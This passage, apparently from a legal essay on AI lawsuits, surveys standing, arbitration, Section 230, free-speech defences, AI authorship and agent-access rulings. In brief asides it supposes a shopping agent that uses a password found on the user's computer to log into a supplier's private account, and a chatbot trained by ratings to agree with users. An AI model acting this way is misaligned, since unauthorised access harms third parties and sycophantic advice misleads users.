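The constitutional limit on federal courts doesn't bind state courts, and some are much more open to plaintiffs. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue over an amusement park's collection of her son's thumbprint without showing any further harm, because the state's biometric privacy statute didn't require it. Thomas predicted in his *TransUnion* dissent that class actions like Ramirez's would move to state courts. But federal courts have exclusive power over copyright cases, so Raw Story couldn't sue in state court instead, and the woman whose sister saved her pills has no negligence claim there either.

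State attorneys general have more freedom to sue, because many consumer protection statutes let them seek penalties or orders against deceptive practices without identifying an injured customer. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records, over claims that the company had overstated its accuracy. The state didn't have to identify a patient harmed by a wrong summary. However, attorneys general have limited staff and can decline a case for any reason.

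### Which court has power over the developer

A plaintiff with standing still needs a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A plaintiff can sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim must relate to the company's own dealings there. Marsh should be able to meet this requirement if Tarnwick sold subscriptions in the state where he lives. A plaintiff whose complaint is about training may find it harder, because the training may have happened in another country.

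Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stability group includes a Delaware company, but Stability argued that its English company had developed the model and that a Delaware court had no power over that company. The parties spent more than two years on this question, including discovery about jurisdiction. In August 2025 Getty dropped the case and filed a new one in federal court in San Francisco. By then a London court had already held a trial in Getty's parallel English case, but no American court had decided anything about the model.

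Venue rules, which determine which of the courts with power over the defendant is the proper one, can also delay a case. Terms of service often name a court near the company's headquarters, and federal judges normally enforce such clauses.

### Arbitration clauses in chatbot terms

Many terms of service also require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, judges generally have to enforce these clauses. The judge must first decide whether the user agreed to the terms, which depends on the design of the sign-up screen. Marsh ticked a box beside a link to Tarnwick's terms, so he will probably have to arbitrate. A less explicit screen may not be enough to show agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the federal appeals court in California refused to send a customer to arbitration, partly because the notice referred to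 "signing up" but the button was worded differently.

Someone who never opened an account has usually not agreed to arbitrate. A person defamed by a chatbot can generally go to court, and so can a publisher whose articles a developer scraped, unless the publisher has an account whose terms cover the dispute. States differ on whether a user's arbitration agreement binds the family in a wrongful-death suit.

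Children can normally cancel their contracts, but that doesn't always keep them out of arbitration. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl had opened a Snapchat account while under the minimum age. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the arbitrator, not the judge, should decide whether her age let her escape the agreement. A child may therefore have to go to arbitration to argue that the agreement doesn't bind her.

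In September 2025, a mother who had sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots that play characters, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had forced her family into arbitration by arguing that her son had accepted its terms at 15. She also said the company had argued that its liability was limited to $100. Character.AI denied this. Outsiders can't easily settle such a disagreement because the public has no right to attend an arbitration or read the file.

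Someone may still examine an AI system after a court sends the case to arbitration. An arbitrator could in principle examine a chatbot thoroughly, order the company to produce its logs, and write a careful decision about the design. But people outside the arbitration might never learn of the decision, and it wouldn't bind any other arbitrator or court.

### What a plaintiff can do at this stage

Some companies let users keep the option of going to court by rejecting the arbitration clause within a fixed period after signing up. OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed 30 days. Users who miss the deadline can still file their arbitration claims as a group, all at once, which is expensive for a company that has promised to pay the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 individual claims, many of them over recordings made by its Echo speakers.

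To show standing, a plaintiff should save the system's exact outputs, with dates and version names, and show how they affected the plaintiff personally. A plaintiff who wants an injunction could also look for an error rate that the company has published. The complaint can leave some gaps where the defendant holds the facts. Rakoff accepted allegations made "on information and belief" about OpenAI's training sets because OpenAI had kept their contents secret. But he dismissed the claims against Microsoft because the complaint tied Microsoft to the removal of credits only through its partnership with OpenAI.

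A plaintiff should have an amended complaint ready in case the judge finds the first one inadequate. McMahon initially denied Raw Story's request to amend because the publishers had not attached a draft. They supplied one two weeks later, according to Raw Story, but she rejected it the following April, again finding no concrete injury. A plaintiff whose claim rests on state law can also consider filing in state court, though the defendant may be able to move the case to federal court. If a federal judge then finds no standing, the case normally goes back to state court, so a defendant who wants to stay in federal court may end up arguing that the plaintiff was injured.

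## Section 230 and free speech defences

A court can dismiss a case on the complaint alone, even if the plaintiff has standing and has avoided arbitration, when the defendant has a defence that applies regardless of what its system did. Online companies often raise two such defences together, Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

### The three-part test

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to two libel cases against early online services. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for CompuServe, which had exercised little or no control over the newsletter in dispute. In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy was liable as the publisher of a user's post, because Prodigy removed some offensive posts and so acted like an editor. Together, the rulings meant that a service took on a greater risk of liability if it moderated posts.

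Under Section 230(c)(1), no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one piece of content can have several providers.

Courts apply a three-part test for Section 230 immunity, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court restated in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else must have provided that information. If all three conditions hold, the claim fails whatever the plaintiff calls it. Courts have dismissed claims for negligence, defective products and unjust enrichment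 as well as libel. Section 230 exempts intellectual property law, so it plays little part in the copyright suits against AI developers.

A judge can often apply this test by reading the complaint. The main disputes are about what it means to treat a company as a publisher, and they began with recommendation algorithms.

### How courts classify a recommendation

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook under federal anti-terrorism law, alleging that its algorithms had brought Hamas posts to the people most likely to be interested in them. The federal appeals court in New York held 2–1 that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that a company that automates those decisions is still publishing. It also found that Facebook hadn't helped to develop the posts, because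 its algorithms passed them on essentially unchanged.

On this reasoning, the algorithm's effect makes no difference. Suppose it had shown Hamas videos to a thousand people who had never looked for them, and ten had then joined the group. Facebook would still win, just as it would if the algorithm had shown the videos only to existing supporters, because in both cases Facebook was distributing other people's posts. The plaintiffs never got the chance to find out which was closer to the truth. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann argued in dissent that when Facebook suggests a friend or a page, it also sends its own message that this particular user will like that friend or page.

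The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State's 2015 attacks on Paris, and her family claimed YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices heard the case in February 2023 alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub made similar claims against Twitter, Google and Facebook.

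In *Taamneh*, all nine justices agreed that the companies would not have been liable for aiding and abetting terrorism even without Section 230. To aid and abet an attack, a company has to take part in it consciously and culpably, and offering everyone the same service and failing to remove the terrorists isn't enough. The *Gonzalez* complaint relied on much the same theory, so the Court sent that case back in a short unsigned opinion without interpreting Section 230.

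Justice Thomas, writing for the Court in *Taamneh*, described the algorithms as "agnostic" about content because they matched any video with any user likely to watch it. But he was summarising the complaint, so the description is not a finding.

Lower courts have since split. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died in 2021 after copying a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had put the video on her personalised page. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived her mother's lawsuit. The Supreme Court had just decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The appeals court reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, nobody else provided it, and Section 230 doesn't apply.

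The federal appeals court in Richmond disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising Dylann Roof, who murdered her father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, and eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015. The court saw ranking a feed as ordinary publishing, like choosing stories for a front page. It added that she couldn't show the algorithm was unreasonably dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another, which made her design claim a claim about content. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

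Both cases were at level 1, and the judges disagreed about how the law should classify a recommendation.

### The Ninth Circuit on appeals and discovery

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, is overseeing thousands of lawsuits over children's use of social media. The plaintiffs include families, school districts and states. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred some of their claims and let others go ahead. Meta, joined by TikTok, appealed at once.

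On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen distinguished immunity from suit, which is a right to avoid the case altogether, from a defence to liability, which is a reason the defendant should not lose. An appeal after trial comes too late to protect immunity from suit, but an appeals court can still give effect to a defence to liability then by throwing out the verdict. The panel held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability.

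Meta relied mainly on another part of the statute, which deals with inconsistent state laws. Under those laws "no cause of action may be brought", and courts may not impose liability. Meta argued that if the second half of that provision protects companies from liability, the first half must protect them from being sued, or it would add nothing. Nguyen thought Congress might have repeated itself to be safe, or wanted to cover injunctions as well as damages. She contrasted the phrase with an antitrust statute in which Congress expressly granted a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Ninth Circuit had called Section 230 "immunity from suit" in several earlier opinions, but Nguyen attributed this to loose wording, since none of those cases had raised the question of immediate appeal.

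Judges can still dismiss cases under Section 230 at the start, but the ruling matters when they refuse. An immediate appeal over immunity usually pauses the disputed claims, and the plaintiff may wait a year or more for any documents. Without that appeal, the company has to hand over documents, send its employees to depositions and perhaps go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 barred the claim. A company can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but Gonzalez Rogers had already turned Meta down. More than 3,000 cases can now proceed, according to *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026). Some may reach level 2 even if Meta is eventually proved right about Section 230.

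Defendants can also raise Section 230 again later in a case. Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of claims that the platforms should have warned users, but allowed them "for now". In Los Angeles, where a jury found against Meta and Google in 2026, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

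### Instagram's design in Massachusetts

Four months before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the highest court in Massachusetts had reached the opposite conclusion about the same phrase, holding that "no cause of action may be brought" gives immunity from suit. It therefore let Meta appeal immediately under state procedure, but Meta lost the appeal.

Massachusetts accuses Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively. The state's complaint describes about forty types of notification that are on by default, a feed that never ends, videos that play automatically, and posts that vanish after a day so that teenagers worry about missing them. It also compares refreshing the feed to playing a slot machine, because the user swipes without knowing what will appear. Meta allegedly added a delay before the new posts to heighten anticipation.

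Meta argued that these are all decisions about how, when and to whom to publish, and that Section 230 protects such decisions, as in *Force*. Justice Dalila Wendlandt found some common sense in this reading but preferred one based on defamation law, which holds a publisher liable for spreading a statement that is itself harmful. The court therefore held that Section 230 bars a claim only if it depends both on the company's spreading other people's information and on the harmful content of that information.

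The claims about Instagram's design did not meet the second condition. The state said the features themselves harmed children whatever the posts were about, for instance by disrupting their sleep. The state also claimed that Meta had misled the public about Instagram's safety, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements.

Wendlandt reread the earlier cases in this light and found that the companies in *Force* and *M.P.* would still have won, because the harm came from what terrorists or racists had posted. Her reading conflicted only with that of Gonzalez Rogers, who had held in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and other features. That ruling, like Wendlandt's, was at level 1. Wendlandt wasn't persuaded by it, so a plaintiff can challenge Instagram's endless feed in a Massachusetts court but not before Gonzalez Rogers.

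The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that the Massachusetts court had severely limited the statute in the state, or perhaps eliminated it. "Eliminated" seems too strong, since by the court's account Meta would still win nearly all the cases it had cited. But a good lawyer can redescribe many complaints about content as complaints about design, and according to Mass Law Blog, the question courts now face is where the boundary between the two lies.

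Where that boundary falls is partly a question of fact. Content always plays some part, since nobody would stay awake to scroll through an empty feed. But a company could show two groups of teenagers the same posts, one group with autoplay and the other without, and measure how long each stays. Large platforms routinely run experiments like this, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss doesn't have the results.

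### The Buffalo shooting cases

In May 2022 Payton Gendron, a white man who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued many companies, arguing that the companies' platforms had addicted and radicalised Gendron. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a state appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, ordered the claims dismissed. The vote was three to two, and the majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (Goldman, 2025).

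New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the result by four to three on November 23, 2026, but mostly for a different reason. The majority opinion is unsigned and six paragraphs long (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). It applied Section 230 only to Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid the statute by calling these services addictive, but never said which features made them so. Even the dissenters agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan had to fail.

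For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority turned to proximate cause, the requirement that a defendant's conduct be closely enough connected to an injury to make the defendant legally responsible. The judges ruled that what Gendron did was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Causation is normally part of the merits, but this was still a threshold ruling because the majority held that the shooting was too remote from the platforms' design even if every allegation was true.

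Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products. However, the products had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then spent a long time planning an attack on other people. She warned that if a correlation between social media use and one user's crime were enough, liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least".

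Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who thought the survivors and families had alleged enough to continue. They noted that Gendron's diary described an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The diary is some evidence of how Gendron saw himself, but it can't show whether the feeds' design, their content or something else in his life caused the decline.

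The companies' win was narrow. Four of the seven judges found the allegation of addictive design adequate, and a footnote limits the causation ruling to cases in which a platform allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiff. A teenager who sued in New York over her own addiction would have a much better chance.

The U.S. Supreme Court may settle some of this. On August 7, Meta asked the justices to review a Nevada ruling, and the first question in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is about the meaning of Section 230(c)(1). Nevada's attorney general also accuses Meta of designing its services to addict young users, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Two weeks later, MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported a second petition challenging the Massachusetts decision.

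Two Rohingya women allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the genocide in Myanmar. They asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and Meta replied that the court didn't need to revisit its reading of Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

### Text that a model writes itself

Marsh's case differs from all of these because no other user wrote the replies he relied on. Tarnwick probably provides an interactive computer service, and Marsh's claim arguably treats it as the speaker of the replies. But Section 230 applies only if someone else provided the information. Anyone responsible "in part" for creating it counts as a provider, and a company whose model composes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at the *Gonzalez*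 hearing, when he said that a program that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick out what others have written. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI.

Tarnwick could answer that the words do come from other people, because its model learned from text that others wrote and Marsh supplied the prompts. Courts don't treat a company as a co-author just because it offers writing tools. They ask whether it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Tarnwick's argument would be strongest if the chatbot had repeated a passage from a patients' forum word for word, much as a search engine displays a snippet, and weakest if the model had put together advice for Marsh that appears nowhere in its training data. To tell these situations apart, a judge would need evidence about the outputs and their sources, and could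 not easily decide from the complaint alone.

The closest rulings concern social media companies. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a user sued X for suspending his accounts, and the judge held that Section 230 barred claims over the suspensions. A platform that suspends an account is deciding whether to carry what the user writes, and even if software makes that decision, the user still wrote the words.

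In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook ads that used his likeness to promote fraudulent investments. He alleged that Meta's software had helped to assemble the ads and decide how they looked. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the complaint left it unclear whether Meta's tools had contributed materially to the fraud. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors made a similar argument about ads for a stock scam. If other judges follow *Forrest*, the more of the content a company's software writes, the harder it will be for the company to end a case under Section 230 before the court looks at evidence.

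When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company relied on the First Amendment and did not plead Section 230. Its lawyers may have thought a Section 230 defence would fail, or may not have wanted to risk an unfavourable precedent for the whole industry. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words.

### The First Amendment as a second route

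The First Amendment restricts lawsuits as well as legislation, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to punish it. A defendant can therefore raise the First Amendment in a motion to dismiss.

Platforms base their free speech defence largely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform which selects and arranges posts according to its own standards is expressing itself, as a newspaper editor does.

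Section 230 and the First Amendment together can block a plaintiff's claim whether it targets the recommended posts or the recommendation itself. Section 230 protects the platform from claims over the posts, since other people wrote them. If the plaintiff instead follows *Anderson* and treats the recommendation as the platform's own speech, the platform relies on the First Amendment. The New York appeals court accepted both arguments in 2025 when it ruled against the Buffalo families.

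Despite these defences, a company can be liable for its own speech, for instance if it lies to customers. Kagan left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to an AI system. To answer these questions, a judge would have to know whether an algorithm carries out an editorial policy or shows people whatever keeps them watching.

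Lower courts do not always accept these defences either. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a highly critical account of the ruling, the court protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) might help Tarnwick more. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia published by Putnam, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no general duty to check them. Tarnwick could argue the same about advice on epilepsy drugs. Marsh would reply that Putnam hadn't written the encyclopedia, whereas Tarnwick trained the model that wrote the replies,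 and that he objects to the training rather than to an idea. The federal judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared, at the complaint stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

### The case for early dismissal

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, defends early dismissal as the point of Section 230. He argues in *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) that most of the lawsuits Section 230 blocks would fail anyway under the First Amendment, but the statute lets a website win at the cheapest stage. Without it, Meta could still afford to fight and win, but a small site might go out of business before its defence succeeded.

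A clinic might threaten to sue two volunteers who run a forum for people with epilepsy over a patient's harsh but truthful review. The volunteers would probably win, but they couldn't afford the $100,000 to defend the case, and deleting the review is free. They would delete it without any court having ruled against it. In a 2008 case, Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit warned that websites without early protection could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick quoted this warning after the August 2026 ruling, in a post collected in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, and noted that Meta and TikTok now face more than 3,000 lawsuits.

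Masnick also disputes Nguyen's account of the statute's history. A committee of both houses added the words "no cause of action may be brought", which weren't in the original House bill. Nguyen thought this change too minor to have created immunity from suit. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230, says the committee added the words to prevent litigation. This is probably the best argument against the Ninth Circuit's ruling, since it gives the disputed phrase a purpose. But Congress may have wanted to prevent lawsuits without granting a right to appeal before trial, and it has spelled out immunity from suit in other statutes.

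The argument from cost is persuasive for lawsuits that deserve to fail. Masnick thinks suits over recommendations deserve to fail because a recommendation is an opinion and the First Amendment protects opinions. That argument is less convincing for the delay that Meta allegedly built into Instagram's refresh, since it's hard to say what opinion a delay expresses. If some design claims are sound, early dismissal ends those too, before anyone has gathered the evidence needed to tell how many there were.

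Massachusetts's highest court tried to separate the two kinds of claim by keeping the protection for content and removing it for harmful features. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief on the state's side, welcomed the decision in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) as a step towards holding companies accountable. Under this approach, the epilepsy forum would keep its protection against the clinic, provided the judge recognised that a complaint about the forum's "design" was really about its content.

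Early dismissal protects less of other people's speech when the defendant is an AI developer. If Tarnwick fears lawsuits, it will change its own product rather than delete a patient's post. It might train the model to be more accurate about medication, or make the chatbot refuse to discuss medication at all, which would deprive many users of information that could have helped them.

### Complaints that get past these defences

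Plaintiffs have done best when they sued over something the company itself had made. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing over Snap's design of the filter, not anything a user had posted. They would have had the same claim even if nobody had published a picture with the filter.

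A complaint should name the harmful feature separately for each defendant. The Buffalo plaintiffs failed to do this for Discord and Twitch. The complaint should also explain how that feature would cause harm regardless of the content it delivered. Claims that a company misled people about safety are useful because they concern the company's own statements. Massachusetts brought such claims alongside its design claims.

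A plaintiff in a chatbot case should quote the replies in full and, if possible, allege that the model composed them rather than copying them from someone else. Marsh could also allege that Tarnwick's use of ratings made the model agree with users on every subject, so that his claim does not depend on one piece of medical advice. If the case is in a federal court in California and the judge lets it proceed, Marsh's lawyers can ask for the training records without waiting for an appeal on Section 230.

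## Rules that look for a human author, inventor or decision-maker

Section 230 makes many cases depend on who provided the words. Other laws can also make a case depend on which person created a picture, entered a computer system, or refused an application. Judges can often identify that person without learning much about the software involved.

### Thaler's two machines

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an image generator he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register one of its pictures, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created the picture.

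The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Judge Patricia Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, acknowledged that the Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but thought the rest of the statute made sense only if authors are human. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's widow and children can inherit certain rights, and transferring copyright requires a signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

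The case reached summary judgment, but the courts still knew only what Thaler had told them about the machine (level 1 on the scale). Neither side stood to gain from checking whether the machine had worked alone. Thaler wanted a machine recognised as an author, so he had good reason to stress its independence, and his account made the Copyright Office's refusal easy to defend.

Thaler later changed his position and told the trial court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which might have made him the author. But he had not argued this before the Copyright Office, and the courts held that he had given up the argument.

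Thaler had already lost a similar case about patents. He had named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". Thaler maintained that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention, and the court accepted this without testing it. It left open whether people can patent inventions they make with help from AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case as well.

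### How much control Jason Allen had

Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued in 2024. Unlike Thaler, Allen says he is the author. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that he refined the image through more than 600 prompts and that using Midjourney was no different from using a camera. Allen's case depends on how much the AI contributed, a question Millett had called "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case.

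The Copyright Office's position rests partly on a claim about the technology. Its January 2025 report on copyrightability concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result, given how generally available systems currently work. An expert could test this by entering one of Allen's prompts a hundred times and measuring how much the pictures differ, or by changing one phrase at a time to see whether the picture changes as requested. If Allen could reliably get the changes he asked for, his comparison with a camera would look much stronger.

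The judge may never see such a test, because courts reviewing an agency's decision normally work from the file the agency had, which makes new experiments hard to introduce. Allen asked for summary judgment in August 2025, and the government asked for the same in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026), the Office's position is that it can register such a work only if the applicant limits the claim to their own contributions. Allen's motion was still pending in early July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September.

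These cases are of little help to an injured person. They concern who can own a picture or an invention, and if there is no human author, nobody owns the copyright. An injured plaintiff does not need to find an author, since a company can be liable for a defective product even if no employee chose the output that did the damage. Millett also wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". She was explaining what "author" means in a 1976 statute and had heard no evidence about what any AI system can do, so a defendant who quotes that sentence as a finding about AI is misusing it.

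### Who "accesses" a website when an agent does the shopping

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

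The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on August 4, 2026. As McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user, not the Assistant, accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

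This court did look at how the product worked. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers gave the instructions. The court instead relied on the fact that only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon.

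That made the route the data took matter more than anything the agent did. If Perplexity ran the same model on its own servers and connected to Amazon from there, the result might be different, even if the agent clicked the same buttons and bought the same kettle. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide to the ruling, advises developers to think carefully about this part of their design. A developer could follow that advice without making its agent any more reliable.

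The ruling also assumes that a user directs the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettle prices, and the agent finds a password on the user's computer and logs into a supplier's private account. The user did not intend that, the agent is not a person, and the developer's servers never contacted the supplier. On a strict reading of the hacking statute, nobody intentionally accessed the account, so the statute might not cover a kind of misbehaviour that alignment research tries to prevent.

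The judges seem to have been wary of going too far. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. Amazon can still use its terms of service to restrict what its customers do. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects future courts to look more closely at how much a developer helps its users, and to treat the developer as the actor once that help passes a threshold that is not yet clear. He thinks this will produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. Closer scrutiny might also produce better evidence about how agents work, since someone would have to show what the developer contributed.

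Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the decision, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On September 10 the court left the decision in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court. The facts the ruling relied on are provisional because it concerned only a preliminary injunction.

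### Air Canada's chatbot

The idea that software is only a tool can also work against a company. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

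Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the airline owed Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

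Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt's screenshot of the reply was enough evidence. Rivers made findings, but only about one wrong answer, so the decision counts as level 4. It doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong or why.

When a court treats an AI system as a tool, liability depends largely on whose tool it is. Perplexity escaped liability under the hacking statute because the Ninth Circuit called the Assistant the user's tool. Rivers treated the chatbot as the airline's tool, and the airline had to pay. Marsh has the easier side of that argument, since Tarnwick built the chatbot, runs it and sells it under its own name. Tarnwick would struggle to blame the chatbot for the advice about his medication, and is more likely to blame Marsh for deciding to stop taking the pills.

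### "A human made the decision"

Deployers often use a similar argument when software helps decide who gets a visa, an insurance payment or a job. They say an employee made the decision and the software only helped. If a court accepts this, the plaintiff may not get to examine the software.

Canadian immigration officers use Chinook 3+, a program that displays condensed information about visa applicants and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. It can also show a risk indicator from a separate algorithm. The government described Chinook as merely a way of displaying information. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, the Federal Court of Canada did not give the applicant in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) access to the Chinook spreadsheets, the officers' working notes or the risk indicator. The government had been deleting the spreadsheets daily,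 and the court considered the notes and the indicator irrelevant. The system had not given this applicant a risk score anyway. The court then ruled that the software had not constrained the officer's reasoning and rejected the challenge on that basis.

That ruling may have been correct, but the applicant had no way to show otherwise. The applicant's lawyer questioned whether an officer who sees a shortened, single-row summary of the evidence is really deciding on the application. In another Chinook case, *Jahanian v. Canada*, the same lawyer made a more specific argument about the ready-made reasons. Officers who doubt that an applicant is telling the truth have to contact the applicant about it, but they can refuse an application for insufficient evidence without doing so. She said that as Chinook spread, the language of insufficient evidence was replacing the language of disbelief in refusals.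 If she is right, the program has deprived some applicants of a chance to respond, even though an officer made every decision.

This would not be hard to investigate. The government could count the reasons given for refusals before and after it introduced Chinook. It could also have two groups of officers decide the same 200 old applications, one group using Chinook and the other reading the full files, and compare the decisions. The court needed neither result because it treated only the officer's final reasoning as relevant.

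### Human discretion and class actions

In the United States, the argument that a human made the decision can also break up a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with similar claims. A judge must first certify the class, which requires the plaintiffs to show, among other things, that its members' claims share a common question.

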